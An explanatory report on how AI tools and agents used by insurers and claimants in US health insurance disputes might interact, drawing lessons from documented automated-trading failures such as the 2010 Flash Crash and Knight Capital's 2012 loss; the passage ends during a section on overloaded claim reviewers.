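# How AI agents on opposing sides of insurance claims could fail together, and what financial markets teach about preventing it

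## What do AI agents do on each side of an insurance claim, and why compare them with traders?

An insurance claim is a request that an insurer pay for something its policy covers. In US health care, the request usually comes from a doctor or hospital rather than the patient, and the insurer may review it both before the treatment and when the bill arrives. Both reviews lead to disputes, and both sides now use artificial intelligence (AI). Insurers and the contractors that review claims for them (the insurer side) use it to sort and approve requests and to look for bills to reduce. Patients, doctors, hospitals and the firms acting for them (the claimant side) use it to write requests, choose billing codes and contest denials.

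Much of this software only helps a person work faster. An AI agent, by contrast, is software built on an AI model that takes actions for someone, such as filing or answering an appeal, with little or no human input at each step. When agents on opposing sides respond to each other, their interaction can cause harm even though each system may work as its owner intended. This is called an emergent failure. Financial markets, where computer programs have traded against each other for decades, have had such failures, and their regulators have tried several remedies. Whether that experience applies to insurance depends on how a claim moves and which people or software handle it.

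### The path of a claim

Suppose a doctor recommends back surgery to a patient who bought her insurance on HealthCare.gov, the federal Marketplace of the Affordable Care Act (ACA). Her insurer requires prior authorization, which means it will pay for the operation only if the doctor gets approval first. The doctor's office sends a request with clinical notes, and the insurer or its contractor decides. In 2025 a Marketplace insurer had 15 days to answer a standard request, according to *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organization. The limit was 14 days in Medicare Advantage (private plans for people on Medicare, the federal program for older and disabled Americans) and in Medicaid managed care (private plans for people on low incomes). Urgent requests had to be answered within 72 hours in all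 three. In January 2026 a federal rule cut the standard limit for Medicare Advantage and Medicaid to seven days. Large insurers usually answer much sooner than the law requires, and the median answer took about a day.

Who may deny the request depends on the type of insurance. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains that in Medicare Advantage, a health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity, and in Medicaid managed care, "an individual" with suitable expertise must make the decision. For private plans, the rules vary by state, but most workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans, which state insurance law generally does not reach.

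If the insurer refuses, the patient or her doctor can appeal, first to the insurer. Federal regulations for private plans give her 180 days to file. A reviewer who did not make the original decision must then answer within 30 days if she is still waiting for the treatment, 60 days if she has already had it, and 72 hours if the case is urgent. If the insurer upholds its denial, she has four months to ask for external review, which covers only certain types of denial. An independent organization then decides, normally within 45 days, and its decision binds the insurer. In Medicare Advantage, an upheld denial goes to an independent reviewer automatically.

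After an approved operation, the hospital submits a claim with billing codes. The insurer can pay the claim, but it can still deny it or downcode it, which means replacing a billed code with a cheaper one. During a long stay, the insurer may also check whether the patient still needs to be in hospital. Some bills from providers outside the insurer's network go to a separate federal arbitration process.

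### How often insurers deny and patients appeal

Insurers deny a minority of requests, and patients contest a minority of those denials. The published percentages are easy to misread because they count different things. The 2024 figures below come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), except those for claims after treatment, which come from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). The 2025 figures come from the same KFF analysis as the response times.

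| Insurance and year | What the figures cover | Denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that overturned the denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | All prior authorization requests | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% (in full or part) |
| Medicare Advantage, 2025 | Standard requests, largest insurers | 12% | No figure | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, 2025 | Standard requests, largest insurers | 14% | No figure | 47% |
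| HealthCare.gov plans, 2025 | Standard requests, largest insurers | 18% | No figure | 43% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, 2024 | In-network claims after treatment | 19% | Under 1% | About 34% |
| Traditional Medicare | Prior authorization for a short list of services | 22.9% (2024) | 6.4% (2022) | 28.7% (2022) |

The two Medicare Advantage rows were calculated differently, so they do not show that denials rose by half in a year. The 2024 figure pools all requests to all insurers. For 2025, KFF averaged the denial rates of six large insurers, weighted by enrollment. UnitedHealth, one of the two largest, receives few requests per member and denies an unusually high share of them, so weighting by members rather than requests raises the average.

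A reversal rate also doesn't measure how often insurers are wrong. People who appeal are unlikely to be a random sample of those refused, and a reversal can mean either that the insurer was wrong or that the first request lacked a document. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that the Medicare Advantage figure may also be high because plans look harder at the first appeal when they know an independent reviewer will see every denial they uphold.

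Patients rarely appeal denied claims, but AI agents could quickly change that by removing the effort involved. In 2024, patients in HealthCare.gov plans appealed about 263,000 of roughly 85 million denied in-network claims, or 0.3%. The data show only 5,881 external appeals, though both appeal totals omit small counts. Besides the effort, many patients don't know they can appeal. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, just 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert. If patients appealed 3% of those denials, insurers would face some 2.5 million appeals even if they denied no more claims. Many of the denials would not be worth appealing, however. Insurers gave administrative reasons, such as duplicate or late claims, for a quarter of them and cited a lack of medical necessity for only 5%.

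### What insurers automate

The most detailed survey of insurers is now almost two years old. Regulators in 16 states questioned 93 health insurers between October 2024 and January 2025, and staff of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the regulators' joint body, analyzed the answers. NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* reports that 84% of the companies used AI somewhere in their health business. The survey defined AI broadly enough to include generalized linear models, a standard statistical technique that few people would now call AI.

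Of the 76 responding companies that sell individual policies, 52 used, planned to use or were exploring AI to review prior authorization requests, and 29 had such a system in production. For denials, the numbers were nine and four. One company described the approval process that its contractor Cohere runs. Software turns faxed and scanned records into structured data and picks out the clinical indications. A model then uses patterns in past requests that clinicians reviewed to estimate the probability that the new request meets the test of medical necessity. If the estimate passes a preset threshold, the system approves the request. Several other respondents described the same arrangement, in which software may approve a request or pass it to a person but may not refuse it.

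In Healthcare Brew's *The AI arms race between insurers, providers has begun*, spokespeople for UnitedHealth and Cigna denied using AI to refuse coverage. Patients suing those two companies and Humana allege that algorithms led to denials without human oversight. The surveys cannot settle the question because they rely on insurers' reports about themselves. Even when a person signs the denial, AI can strongly influence the decision by assembling the evidence and writing the summary the reviewer works from. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) warns that such summaries may give the reviewer a preconceived idea of the right answer.

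Insurers also use AI on the bill after treatment. Of the 54 individual-market insurers that used or were considering AI in utilization management (checking whether care is necessary and appropriate), 18 listed downcoding among the uses.

The federal government has also begun a test. On January 1, 2026, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, launched the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington. Traditional Medicare had previously required prior authorization for only a few kinds of service. WISeR adds skin substitutes for chronic wounds, electrical nerve stimulator implants, orthopedic pain management, incontinence devices, and the diagnosis and treatment of impotence. Technology companies use AI to help review the requests. Under terms CMS announced in 2025, these contractors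 receive a percentage of the spending their reviews prevent, adjusted for quality measures, so they earn more when Medicare pays for less. CMS requires a licensed clinician to make any decision against coverage, so the software cannot deny a request alone, but the contractors still have a financial incentive to reduce spending.

Health care is the only field where the evidence covers both sides of a claim. In motor and home insurance, good evidence is hard to find on the drivers, homeowners and injury lawyers who face the insurers. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) compared the health results with earlier NAIC surveys and found that 88% of motor insurers and 70% of home insurers used AI, planned to or were exploring it, against 92% of health insurers. The motor and home surveys used a narrower definition, so the gap in actual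 use may be smaller or reversed. The motor figure is also old, since *NAIC survey* (Hilton, 2023) reported it in March 2023.

### What providers and patients automate

On the claimant side, providers use AI before any dispute exists. Ambient scribes are programs that listen to a consultation and write the clinical note on which the bill is later based. They save doctors typing, and KFF notes that they can also help a provider assign codes that pay more. O'Reilly (2026), in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, reported an American Medical Association (AMA) survey of nearly 1,700 doctors, in which 28% used AI to document billing codes, medical charts or visit notes. That figure covers all three uses, so the share who use AI for billing alone could be much lower. LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, reported in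 September that insurers blame such billing tools for rising costs, while the toolmakers blame the billing system.

Prior authorization is an obvious target for automation. Insurers have no direct access to a patient's medical record and rely on summaries, often prepared by non-clinical staff, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*. An AI tool can pull the relevant facts from the record, explain why the patient needs the treatment and check that nothing is missing. When insurers still refuse, other tools estimate which denials an appeal is most likely to overturn and draft the letters. A co-owner of Renew Wellness, a chain of physiotherapy clinics, told Healthcare Brew that a tool called Spry had cut this work from hours to minutes, and that without it the chain would have to turn patients away. This is one customer's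 account, but it fits the burden doctors describe. Physicians completed an average of 40 prior authorization requests a week in an AMA poll of 1,000 physicians in December 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Docs remain skeptical of insurers' pledge to ease prior auth*.

Patients now have tools of their own. According to an April blog post, *3rd player enters the AI arms race between payers and health systems* (2026), the company Claimable charges $50 to generate an appeal letter from a patient's case details and file it with the insurer, sometimes sending copies to executives, politicians and journalists. Sheer Health lets people upload bills and ask about their coverage. *AI vs. AI* (Vollers, 2025) describes the service as a mix of AI and human staff that answers questions for free and charges to fight a denial.

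### Drafting tools, agents and the evidence for each

Most of these products draft letters that a nurse or billing clerk reads before deciding whether to send them. This review limits how fast and how often the two sides can respond to each other. An agent that files on its own removes that limit. It can answer a denial as soon as it arrives and contest a $40 charge that no clerk would spend an afternoon on.

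Agents of this kind exist, although nobody has published a good count. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Take On Healthcare's Paperwork So Doctors Can Focus on Patients* (October 2026) listed insurance appeals among the jobs that health care agents are taking on. Fawad Butt, a former chief data officer of UnitedHealthcare, told Healthcare Brew that insurers face a deluge of appeals from providers who bought an agent that "essentially keeps appealing everything", and that insurers have to respond with "old technology and humans". Butt has an interest in the story because he co-founded a company that sells agents to both sides. On the insurer side, 54 of the 84 companies in the NAIC survey said that none of their AI ran without human intervention, while 21 said 5% did and two said 75% did. Some of the 54 did not use AI for decisions at all, and one respondent complained that the question was "very poorly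 worded".

The most prominent academic study, by Michelle Mello and three Stanford colleagues in the January 2026 issue of *Health Affairs*, shows which AI tools companies sell but not how well those tools perform. It covered 21 predictive and generative tools, by the count of BenefitsPRO (2026). The researchers looked at what vendors offer online and drew on their own ethical assessments of provider tools at Stanford's hospitals. Their main finding is that most tools serve either insurers or providers, while a few newer vendors serve both. They write that concrete evidence on use and effectiveness "remains scarce". They see real benefits in automating clear approvals, completing requests properly and making it easier to appeal. They also found that some administrative staff who prepared requests with generative AI had very little understanding of its weaknesses.

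There is thus almost no documentation of two agents dealing directly with each other, one filing and the other answering with no person in between. In the most likely form today, which is harmless, an automatic system approves an AI-written request. That probably happens every day, given how many insurers and providers use the two kinds of tool, but no survey measures it. Older channels still slow things down. Doctors in the AMA poll said they most often complete requests for medical services by telephone. Federal rules will soon require some health plans to open standard data connections to providers, and a group of large insurers has pledged to expand real-time approvals by 2027. Both steps should help patients get answers sooner, and they also make it easier for programs to deal directly with each other.

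### Why compare claims with trading?

In the stock market, a trader sends an exchange an order, an instruction to buy or sell a number of shares, usually with a limit on the price. The exchange keeps unfilled orders in an order book, with buyers on one side and sellers on the other. If the highest buyer offers $10.00 and the lowest seller asks $10.02, no shares change hands until somebody accepts the other side's price. Market makers are firms that keep orders on both sides of the book and earn the two-cent difference when they buy from one trader and sell to another. They supply much of the market's liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price much. When they withdraw, a person who has to sell 10,000 shares soon uses up the offers to buy near $10.00 and must accept $9.90 or $9.50. Many market makers now use high-frequency trading, in which computers place, change and cancel orders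 within fractions of a second, largely in reaction to other orders.

The comparison is worth trying because trading programs react to each other's orders. Every order changes the order book, and the next program responds to the changed book. This is a feedback loop, in which each side's response becomes the other side's next input. Claims disputes have begun to show the same pattern at a slower pace. In July 2025 the head of the insurer Elevance accused some hospitals of using AI to make patients look sicker on paper. The head of Centene, another insurer, said that as hospitals adopted AI for billing, her company was adopting it for checking bills to keep pace, Healthcare Brew reported. Mello and colleagues describe a less visible loop. Tools that predict whether an appeal will succeed learn from the insurer's past behavior. If an insurer has seldom given way on a treatment, the tools will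 rate appeals against it as unlikely to succeed, so providers will file fewer of them and the insurer will have less reason to change.

Markets also have a long and detailed record of failure, which claims disputes lack. Exchanges log orders to a fraction of a second, so investigators can reconstruct what each firm's program did and in what sequence, and regulators have had years to see the drawbacks of their safeguards. The record of a contested claim is scattered among a clinic, an insurer, its contractors and perhaps an external reviewer. But the two settings also differ greatly. Patients are not interchangeable, as shares of one company are. A market maker can stop trading for the afternoon if conditions are poor, while an insurer must answer every appeal by a legal deadline, and the patient waiting for back surgery can't take her claim elsewhere.

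## How have automated traders caused failures that nobody intended?

Market makers can stop trading when conditions are poor, which contributed to three well-documented failures: the losses of computer-driven hedge funds in August 2007, the Flash Crash in US shares in May 2010, and a sharp swing in US government bonds in October 2014. The trading firm Knight Capital's loss of more than $460 million in August 2012 is often listed with these, but it came from a software fault at a single company and is useful here mainly as a contrast.

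Unlike today's AI agents, the programs in these cases followed rules that people had written. Several of the most important rules were only a sentence long, which makes it easier to see how reasonable rules combined to produce a result nobody wanted.

### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

The crash began in trading of the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Each E-mini contract was then worth about $55,000. Investors use them to bet on the whole stock market or to limit their losses if shares they own fall.

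The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, published a joint report that autumn. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprinted an edited version of the report's summary. Prices were already falling on May 6 because of fears about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m., buy orders in the E-mini order book had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

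At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it held. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. That rule is fairly cautious in normal conditions, because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of willing buyers, and a seller who remains a small part of it shouldn't move the price much. Within the previous year, the same company had made a sale at least as large, using manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes for all 75,000 this time.

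High-frequency traders were probably among the first buyers. These firms hold positions only briefly. After building up about 3,300 contracts, they sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. In those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts in total, a third of the market's volume, while the price fell by about 3%.

Their trading also sped up the sell program. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders pass the same contracts among themselves until volume reaches 20,000, the program sells 1,800, even though no new investor has appeared to buy them. The regulators found that the program sold faster in response to the extra volume, even though outside buyers had arguably not yet absorbed all of its earlier orders.

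By 2:45 p.m. very few outside buyers were left. In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The regulators called this "hot-potato" volume. Waiting buy orders dropped to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7% in 15 seconds. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed.

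The sell program kept running. It had sold about 35,000 contracts while the price was falling, so it must have sold most of the other 40,000 in the six minutes after the pause, while the price was rising. The market absorbed this larger quantity in less time once buyers had returned, so the sale was not enough by itself to cause a crash.

### How the fall spread to individual shares

Some traders make money from price gaps between related products. As the E-mini became cheap, they bought it and sold the matching shares, or a fund that holds all the shares in the index. This trading usually helps by keeping prices consistent, but on May 6 it spread the fall from futures to the stock market.

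Many firms that supplied liquidity in shares had programmed their systems to pause after a large price move. The pauses gave staff time to check whether the data were wrong, how much the firm had lost and whether the exchanges might cancel its trades. Pausing is sensible for one firm, but many systems paused at about the same time, and a significant number of firms then withdrew completely. Others came back with worse prices or smaller orders. Some went back to trading by hand and could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen almost tenfold.

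Market makers required to quote prices continuously could do so with "stub quotes", prices so far from the market that nobody expected them to be used. Once the real buyers had left, orders to sell at the best available price reached these quotes, and some shares sold for a penny. Others traded at $100,000. Many of the orders came from small investors, including standing instructions to sell if a share fell to a certain price. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from those securities' 2:40 prices.

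After the close, the exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator agreed to cancel those trades. If an investor's shares had sold at half their earlier price, the sale was not cancelled because the drop did not reach the 60% limit. Several trading firms told the regulators that the choice of limit had not been transparent and that uncertainty about cancellations affected their willingness to trade.

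### What high-frequency traders did and did not cause

In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined the role of the fast traders more closely. They had records of every E-mini trade, with account numbers, for the day of the crash and the three days before it. Traders in this market have no official categories, so the researchers sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behavior. They classed accounts as intermediaries if they bought and sold all day but held little at any moment. Among other tests, an account's position at the end of the day had to average no more than 5% of what it had traded. They labeled the 16 busiest intermediaries high-frequency traders and the rest, about 190 on a typical day, market makers. The 16 high-frequency traders accounted for roughly a third of all trading.

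These firms were too small to have stopped the fall, given the amount of selling. The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the low, investors who were reducing their positions for the day sold about 30,000 more contracts than other investors bought. A separate group of traders bought most of the excess, and many of them were probably selling shares at the same time.

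The researchers then tested whether the high-frequency traders had changed their behavior by measuring, second by second, how the firms' holdings moved with the price. While the price fell, this relationship was not significantly different from that of the preceding days for the high-frequency traders, but it did change for the market makers. The high-frequency traders' result is evidence against the popular idea that they panicked or suddenly turned on the market. It isn't conclusive, because the fall lasted only about 800 seconds, and a test on so short a period could miss a real change. Kirilenko and colleagues also avoided causal claims, since prices and holdings affect each other.

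Their usual behavior still did some harm, however. On the three ordinary days, high-frequency traders made 34% of the purchases that accepted another trader's waiting offer. They bought 58% of the last 100 contracts sold before the price rose, but only 15% of the first 100 at the new price. The pattern fits what economists call quote sniping, in which a fast trader accepts a slower trader's out-of-date price before the slower one can change it. In a busy market, this costs the slower trader a few dollars per contract. When hardly any buy orders are left, taking the last ones at a given price pushes the market down to the next price.

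The two accounts largely agree. High-frequency traders did not start the crash and were a minor part of the net selling, but they probably made it worse by selling about 2,000 contracts near the bottom and by adding volume that sped up the sell program. The regulators based part of their account on an early version of the same paper, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the accounts were independent.

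CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, disputed the regulators' emphasis on one large sale. It argued that the E-mini market kept absorbing orders and was deeper than the market for the main stock index fund, though it had an obvious interest in that conclusion. US authorities later accused a London trader of spoofing in the E-mini that day, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them.

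The best-supported explanation is a feedback loop based on a poor measure of demand. The sell program used trading volume to judge whether there were willing buyers, but other programs could create volume without any willing buyers. The loop required a market that was already thin, a seller with no price limit, and intermediaries that could take on little risk. The more extreme prices in individual shares also required many firms to leave the market at the same time.

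### Hedge funds that sold together in August 2007

Three years earlier, in the week of August 6, 2007, a number of quantitative long/short hedge funds had unprecedented losses over several days rather than several minutes, even though a general rise or fall in the market should have little effect on such funds. They use statistical models to buy shares that look cheap and "short" those that look expensive, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. The two halves of the portfolio offset each other when the whole market rises or falls.

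Hedge funds don't publish their holdings, so in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) simulated a simple strategy of the same type. It bought the shares that had just done worst and shorted those that had just done best. The simulated strategy lost nearly 7% in the three days to August 9 and regained almost 6% on August 10. A temporary wave of forced selling would explain such a quick recovery, whereas bad news about the companies would not.

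Their hypothesis is that one or more large portfolios had to be closed quickly. The owner was probably a fund with several strategies or a bank's own trading desk, and may have been responding to a margin call, a lender's demand for more collateral. Closing the portfolio meant selling the shares it owned and buying back the ones it had shorted. Both moved prices against every other fund with similar positions. Those funds lost money and reduced their own positions, which moved prices further in the same direction.

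Borrowing made this much more powerful. In a simplified example, a fund holds $800 million of shares, bought with $100 million from its investors and $700 million of loans. If the shares fall by 3%, the fund loses $24 million, leaving $776 million in shares and only $76 million of its investors' money. To return to its original ratio of eight dollars in shares for each dollar of investors' money, it must cut its holdings to $608 million by selling more than a fifth of its shares. If ten funds own the same shares, the first fund's sales push down the price and cause the next fund's loss.

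In a later paper, Khandani and Lo (2011) used records of individual transactions to date the selling. Their simulations pointed to a small episode on August 1, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on August 6, from the market's opening until 1:00 p.m. Both began with shares in financial companies and with two common types of model-driven portfolio. They also concluded that market makers temporarily withdrew capital starting on August 8, just as the funds needed someone to trade with.

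This evidence is circumstantial, since it comes from simulated portfolios and the papers do not identify the original seller. Still, the hypothesis explains both the losses and the rebound, which an ordinary fall in share values does not.

This failure came from crowding, in which separate firms hold similar positions and a loss for one becomes a loss for all. It depended on borrowed money, rules that forced funds to sell after a loss, and too few buyers outside the group. It did not depend on speed. The funds didn't have to watch each other or know how much their positions overlapped, because each fund's selling lowered prices for the others. Selling to reduce risk after a loss is what a careful lender would want each fund to do.

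### Knight Capital's faulty server

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the firm's failure in detail. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The fault was in a router, a program that splits each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The router had a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left in the code. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more small orders once they had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

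In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was due to start on August 1. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed the mistake.

From about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran the old code, and because the counter had moved, it kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled.

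Knight's staff tried to find the problem while the system was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven good servers. That left the old code running on those servers too, and they began to fail in the same way.

Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight had accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others, and it lost more than $460 million. The account that held the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the router.

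In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all the trades during those 45 minutes and the price moved by more than 10%. As a result, some investors paid too much and others got a bargain. The failure affected the market, but it was not an emergent failure.

Knight's faulty server ignored even its own completed trades, so it would have sent much the same orders whatever other traders did, whereas the speed of the 2010 sell program depended on how much everyone else was trading. Knight could have found its error by testing its own software, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. Testing the 2010 sell program on its own would have revealed little beyond its missing price limit.

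The installation error became a disaster because Knight had no automatic stop. The disaster also required untested code, a direct connection to the market and staff with no instructions on when to disconnect it. Knight had received a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company fixed that problem but did not check whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. It later paid $12 million to settle the charges over August 2012, in the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to the market.

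### The Treasury market on October 15, 2014

The US government borrows by selling bonds called Treasuries. In 2014 the Treasury market was worth $12.7 trillion and was among the easiest in the world to trade in. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns at the current price, so yields fall when prices rise. Analysts measure yields in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

On the morning of October 15, weak US retail sales figures pushed yields down, which was a normal reaction. Then, between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., with no comparable news, the yield on the ten-year Treasury dropped by about 16 basis points and came back up. Its price rose a little over 1% and fell back within those 12 minutes. That was extraordinary for Treasuries, though it would be unremarkable for a single company's shares.

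Five public bodies investigated and published their joint findings in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015). Over the whole day, the ten-year yield moved within a range of 37 basis points but closed only six basis points below its opening level, according to a summary by the law firm Proskauer. Some press accounts wrongly placed the entire 37-point range within the 12 minutes. Treasury & Risk's *Banks Called Out for Treasuries Volatility* (2015) reported that larger moves in a day had happened only three times since 1998, each time after a major policy announcement.

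The investigators found that the quantity of orders waiting in the order book had already declined before 9:33. For about six minutes, banks that normally traded in large amounts made few offers or none. High-frequency firms kept trading, and volume that day set a record, but often the same firm was on both sides of a trade. This can happen when a firm runs several independent programs and one sells to another. Like the hot-potato trading of 2010, such trades add to the volume without changing the firm's total risk.

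But the investigators found no equivalent of the mutual fund's large sale, and their analysis "did not reveal a clear, single cause of the price movement". They pointed to a combination of conditions, including a change in investors' attitude to risk, the shrinking order book and changes in who was supplying liquidity. None of these explains why the price rose sharply at 9:33 rather than an hour earlier, or why it reversed a few minutes later. Liberty Street Economics' *Just Released* (2015), by staff of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, described the report as preliminary and the rise and fall in prices as having no clear cause.

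The most plausible mechanism is a self-reinforcing withdrawal of liquidity. A bank or trading firm that sees prices moving quickly protects itself by offering to trade less. The next order then moves the price further, which gives other firms more reason to hold back. This requires a market in which the main suppliers of liquidity can reduce their orders at will and all watch the same signs of danger. It may not require a large or mistaken order to start it, in which case a regulator cannot prevent every such event by looking for reckless traders. That conclusion is weaker than those for 2010 and 2012, since the investigators may have missed the trigger.

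### What automated trading does on ordinary days

These episodes happened on a few days in a decade. On the other days, automation probably made trading cheaper. An investor who buys a share and immediately sells it again loses the spread, the gap between the buying and selling prices, to market makers. A narrower spread saves money for everyone who trades, including pension funds and small savers.

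It is hard to show that algorithms narrowed the spread, because much else was changing in markets at the same time. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) addressed this by comparing stocks on the New York Stock Exchange. In 2003 the exchange began to publish its best prices automatically, which made algorithmic trading easier. It introduced the change for different groups of stocks on different dates, so the researchers could compare stocks that already had the new system with stocks that did not yet have it. Algorithmic trading increased after the change and spreads narrowed, mainly for the shares of large companies. But the market was fairly calm at the time, and the researchers left open whether the benefit would hold in a turbulent one.

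CFTC staff studied six years of trading in 30 of the busiest futures contracts and found that automated orders became more common with little effect on long-term volatility, according to Hedge Fund Law Report's *CFTC Finds Increasing Use of Automated Orders for Futures Contracts*. The study was not about movements within a day, so it has little bearing on events like the Flash Crash.

Sudden price breaks also tend to be short. On May 6, 2010, most securities were back at sensible prices by about 3:00 p.m., and more than 98% of the shares traded in the worst 20 minutes sold within 10% of their earlier price. The Treasury market recovered in 12 minutes, and the strategy that Khandani and Lo simulated recovered most of its loss in a day. These examples can't establish how often prices recover in general, because people tend to call a sudden fall a flash crash only when the price recovers. A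 recovery also doesn't help an investor who sold at the bottom or a fund that had to close its positions the day before.

Brogaard and colleagues (2018), in *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*, studied many sudden price moves. They found that when a single stock moved sharply, high-frequency traders on average supplied liquidity, which helped to steady it. When several stocks moved sharply at the same time, these traders took more liquidity than they supplied.

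## Which of these failures could happen in a claims dispute?

The trading failures depended on conditions that claims disputes share only in part.

| Condition | Trading | Claims disputes |
|---|---|---|
| A shared price | Programs watch the same price, and any trade can move it | None. Each claim depends on one patient's plan and records |
| How fast actions become final | Almost at once, with rare cancellations | Over months, because appeals can reverse a decision |
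| Freedom to walk away | Most market makers can stop at any moment | Insurers must answer. Patients and doctors can give up |
| Limited reviewing capacity | Little review. The limit is how much risk buyers will take | Staff must review many denials and appeals |
| Losses that force further action | Lenders can make a fund sell within days | Rare. Insurers adjust premiums, contracts and rules over months |
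| Who bears the cost of delay | Whoever holds the shares while the price moves | The patient before treatment, usually the provider afterward |

### Why a crash within minutes is unlikely

The most important difference from financial markets is that insurance claims have no shared price. In May 2010, each large sale of E-minis made everyone else's E-minis worth less, and traders then spread the fall to individual shares. But an insurer that refuses one patient's back surgery doesn't change what it owes the next patient. If faulty software refused 10,000 requests in an hour, that would be a serious error, but the 10,001st patient would have the same coverage as before, and other insurers would have no new reason to refuse anyone.

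A claims dispute also allows far more time to correct a mistake. If the surgery patient and her insurer each used all the time that the rules for private plans allow, about 13 months would pass between her first request and the external reviewer's decision. A dispute has few steps, too. *Claims procedure*, the federal regulation for employer plans in the eCFR, the government's online rulebook, bars health plans from requiring more than two appeals before a patient may sue. Plans can offer further voluntary appeals, but that still adds up to only a handful of steps, while high-frequency traders traded 27,000 contracts with one another in 14 seconds.

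Claims disputes also have no margin calls. The nearest equivalent is when a small medical practice can't pay its staff until an insurer pays the practice's bills. The practice may have to accept a reduced payment or stop seeing that insurer's members. This harms the practice and its patients but doesn't lower what the insurer owes anyone else.

The legal deadlines offer less protection than they seem to, because they are all maximums and an insurer may answer in a second. Employer plans face the same limits as Marketplace insurers before treatment and have 30 days to decide claims after it. They can extend either non-urgent limit once by 15 days. The newer seven-day limit in Medicare Advantage and Medicaid can be extended to 14 days, according to Manatt's *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs*.

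Exchanges are likely to get faster soon. The federal rule on data connections, which excludes drugs, generally applies from January 2027 (CMS, 2024). A provider's software will be able to look up which documents a request needs, submit it, and receive an approval, a specific reason for denial or a request for more information. An agent could use the reason for a denial to revise the request and resend it at once. The two-appeal rule doesn't cover fresh requests, and CMS wants insurers to give specific reasons partly so that providers can resubmit. Two agents could then go through dozens of rounds over one patient in an afternoon. But this wouldn't change the outcome for anybody else, which is the main reason to doubt that a market-style crash could happen.

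### Overloaded reviewers

When an insurer has too few reviewers, people wait longer, much as prices fall when a market has too few buyers. Good public data on reviewers' spare capacity are hard to find, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose an insurer's staff can decide 1,000 appeals a day and normally receive 900. If AI tools raise the number of appeals to 1,200 a day, the backlog grows by 200 a day. After 150 days it reaches 30,000, so a new appeal waits 30 days, which is the legal limit when the patient has not yet had the treatment. Every such appeal filed after that is decided late. If filings instead jump to 3,000 a day, the insurer reaches the limit in 15 days.

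The insurer's response could make the problem worse. Since software can often approve care but not refuse it, the quickest way to clear the queue is to approve more appeals. That helps the patients who appealed, including some with weak cases, and shows the claimant side that appealing works. If the insurer instead gives its reviewers less time for each case, they will uphold more bad denials, and more patients will turn to external reviewers, whose time is also limited.

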